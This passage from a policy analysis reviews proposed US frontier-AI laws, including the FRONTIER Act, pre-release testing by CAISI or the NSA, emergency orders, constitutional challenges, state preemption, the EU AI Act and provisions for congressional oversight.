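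*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes that office's workload, which would include licensing verifiers, reviewing every incident report from developers and advising on emergency orders. The new Under Secretary would also have 180 days to write three sets of rules. An authorisation permits spending but doesn't provide the money, so sponsors who want capable reviewers also need appropriators to fund them.

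Delay has drawbacks even when the review works. If a model's release waits until May 1, a hospital cannot use it in April to find holes in its network, and a rival abroad may release something similar in the meantime. The June order has trusted partners wait until after the government's access period. A drafter could instead let the developer give the model to selected defenders during the review and delay only the public release. A long wait would hurt small developers most, so a revenue threshold helps them, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model.

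The law could guard against leaks by requiring testers to work on the developer's own servers wherever possible and to log what they do. The FRONTIER Act already lets developers insist that compliance auditors examine sensitive material on their premises. This approach may not work for classified tests, since the NSA will not want to expose its benchmark to the company whose model it is testing. For those tests, the law would need to set security standards for the government's copy of the model and require the government to delete it by a fixed date.

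Open-weight models strengthen the case for early review but make enforcement harder. Once anyone can download a model, no one can recall it, so a test after release comes too late. Beyer's bill exempts fully open-source models. The Kill Switch Act covers only developers that also offer their model as a service and earn large sums from it. The FRONTIER Act treats releasing a model's weights as a substantial modification, which would require a new public report but no government test.

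No American law can make a Chinese laboratory submit a model it releases from China. Gottheimer's answer is a companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. He and Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, introduced it on October 1, according to MeriTalk. It would protect federal agencies but do little about the private businesses that already use these models. CAISI can keep testing such models after release, and a statute could set a deadline for those tests.

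Companies could also challenge compulsory review under the Constitution, for example by arguing that publishing a model, especially its code, is speech and that the government may not require permission to speak. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, that computer source code can be protected speech. Whether that extends to a model's weights is unsettled. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's film licensing system because it did not ensure a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. A short deadline and a right of appeal would therefore help a review law survive a challenge.

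A second argument concerns searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court rejected a law that let police inspect hotel registers on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they had to comply. A bill's drafters can give developers that chance before officials enter their systems.

The FRONTIER Act's weakness is that court review of emergency orders could come too late. Suppose the Commerce Secretary served a provisional emergency order on March 1, 2027. The developer could apply for a hearing by March 11, and the department would have until April 10 to rule. A court could not review the order on ordinary grounds until the Secretary made it final, which he could do as late as April 15. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a dispute of that length would end before a court could review it on those grounds.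 Letting developers go to court earlier would fix this with little downside, since the bill lets the order stay in force while the judge decides.

### State and European rules

A weak federal law could block stronger state ones. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers about disclosure, outside audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk. It would also bar state rules that make outside certification a condition of release. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Since the bill requires no government test before release, its passage could leave the country without a compulsory test at either the federal or state level.

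Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, similarly called the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought its sweeping effect on state laws made it harmful on balance. Trahan's rewrite would reportedly override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, which would meet much of this objection. But companies would then still face different rules in different states, the problem Obernolte wanted to solve.

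The European Union's AI Act already requires developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American bills' figure. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents and test a model itself. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. CAISI cannot compel a company to cooperate. The Act does not require approval before release.

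### Provisions that would help later committees

Most of the bills require some kind of report to Congress, but whether members can use it depends on the details. Beyer's bill gives the Federal Trade Commission a year to write its rules, which would apply 90 days later. The Commission's only report on enforcing them is due within the same year, so it could arrive before the rules apply. The first report should be due after a full year of operation, and further reports should follow.

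Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would get a yearly report on safety incidents, starting by January 1, 2028, with the details anonymised and combined. The report would be enough to spot a trend, but a committee that wants to question a particular company would need a second, confidential version with names and dates.

The same bill's rule on emergency orders is better. The Commerce Secretary would have three days to send Congress each order with the reasons and any technical assessment, in unclassified form as far as possible. The bill should add the House Science Committee and both chambers' Intelligence and Armed Services committees to the list of recipients.

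The notice rule should also cover more than formal orders. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only lawful way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who cited another reason, such as the foreign military use that Lutnick cited in June, could argue that export law was still available and that no notice was due. The rule also would not clearly cover a phone call asking a company to wait. A drafter could require notice within three days whenever an official orders or asks a developer to delay, limit or change a model, or to stop research, whatever law the official relies on, if any.

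Confidentiality clauses need an exception for Congress. The June draft would bar CAISI from publishing information a company shares voluntarily unless the company consents, and would bar any government from using that information to regulate the company's related activity. The first rule encourages companies to be candid, but an agency might cite it to refuse a congressional committee's request for information. The second could leave officials aware of a danger but unable to act on it. A sentence stating that nothing in the section limits disclosure to Congress would settle the first problem, and an exception for serious threats to life would ease the second.

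GAO needs access to the reviewers' records. The FRONTIER Act would usefully require it to report annually on private verifiers and their independence, but not on how well the government performs its own role. If the NSA becomes the reviewer, the statute should state that GAO may see the test files, because the President can otherwise keep GAO from suing for records he designates as foreign intelligence.

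Employees would be another source of information. The June draft would bar AI companies from retaliating against workers who lawfully report violations of federal AI law, and would entitle a worker who won a case to reinstatement and double back pay, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The FRONTIER Act dropped this protection. A committee that depends on companies' own reports has good reason to restore it, and could extend it to scientists at CAISI and the NSA who report pressure to change a finding.

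Both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act let the Commerce Secretary appoint the official in charge. If the Senate had to confirm that person, senators could ask whether the nominee would testify and report interference. A removal would also attract more attention than CAISI's changes of director did in 2026. Confirmation can take months, so the law should also specify who serves in the meantime and for how long.

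The June draft would end CAISI's statute after three years. An expiry date forces Congress to reconsider the programme and lets members withhold renewal if reports have not arrived. But the statute can also lapse because Congress doesn't act in time. A 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks, which the same draft would renew, lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 for this reason. A safer version would keep the testing duty in place and let only the power to block releases expire.
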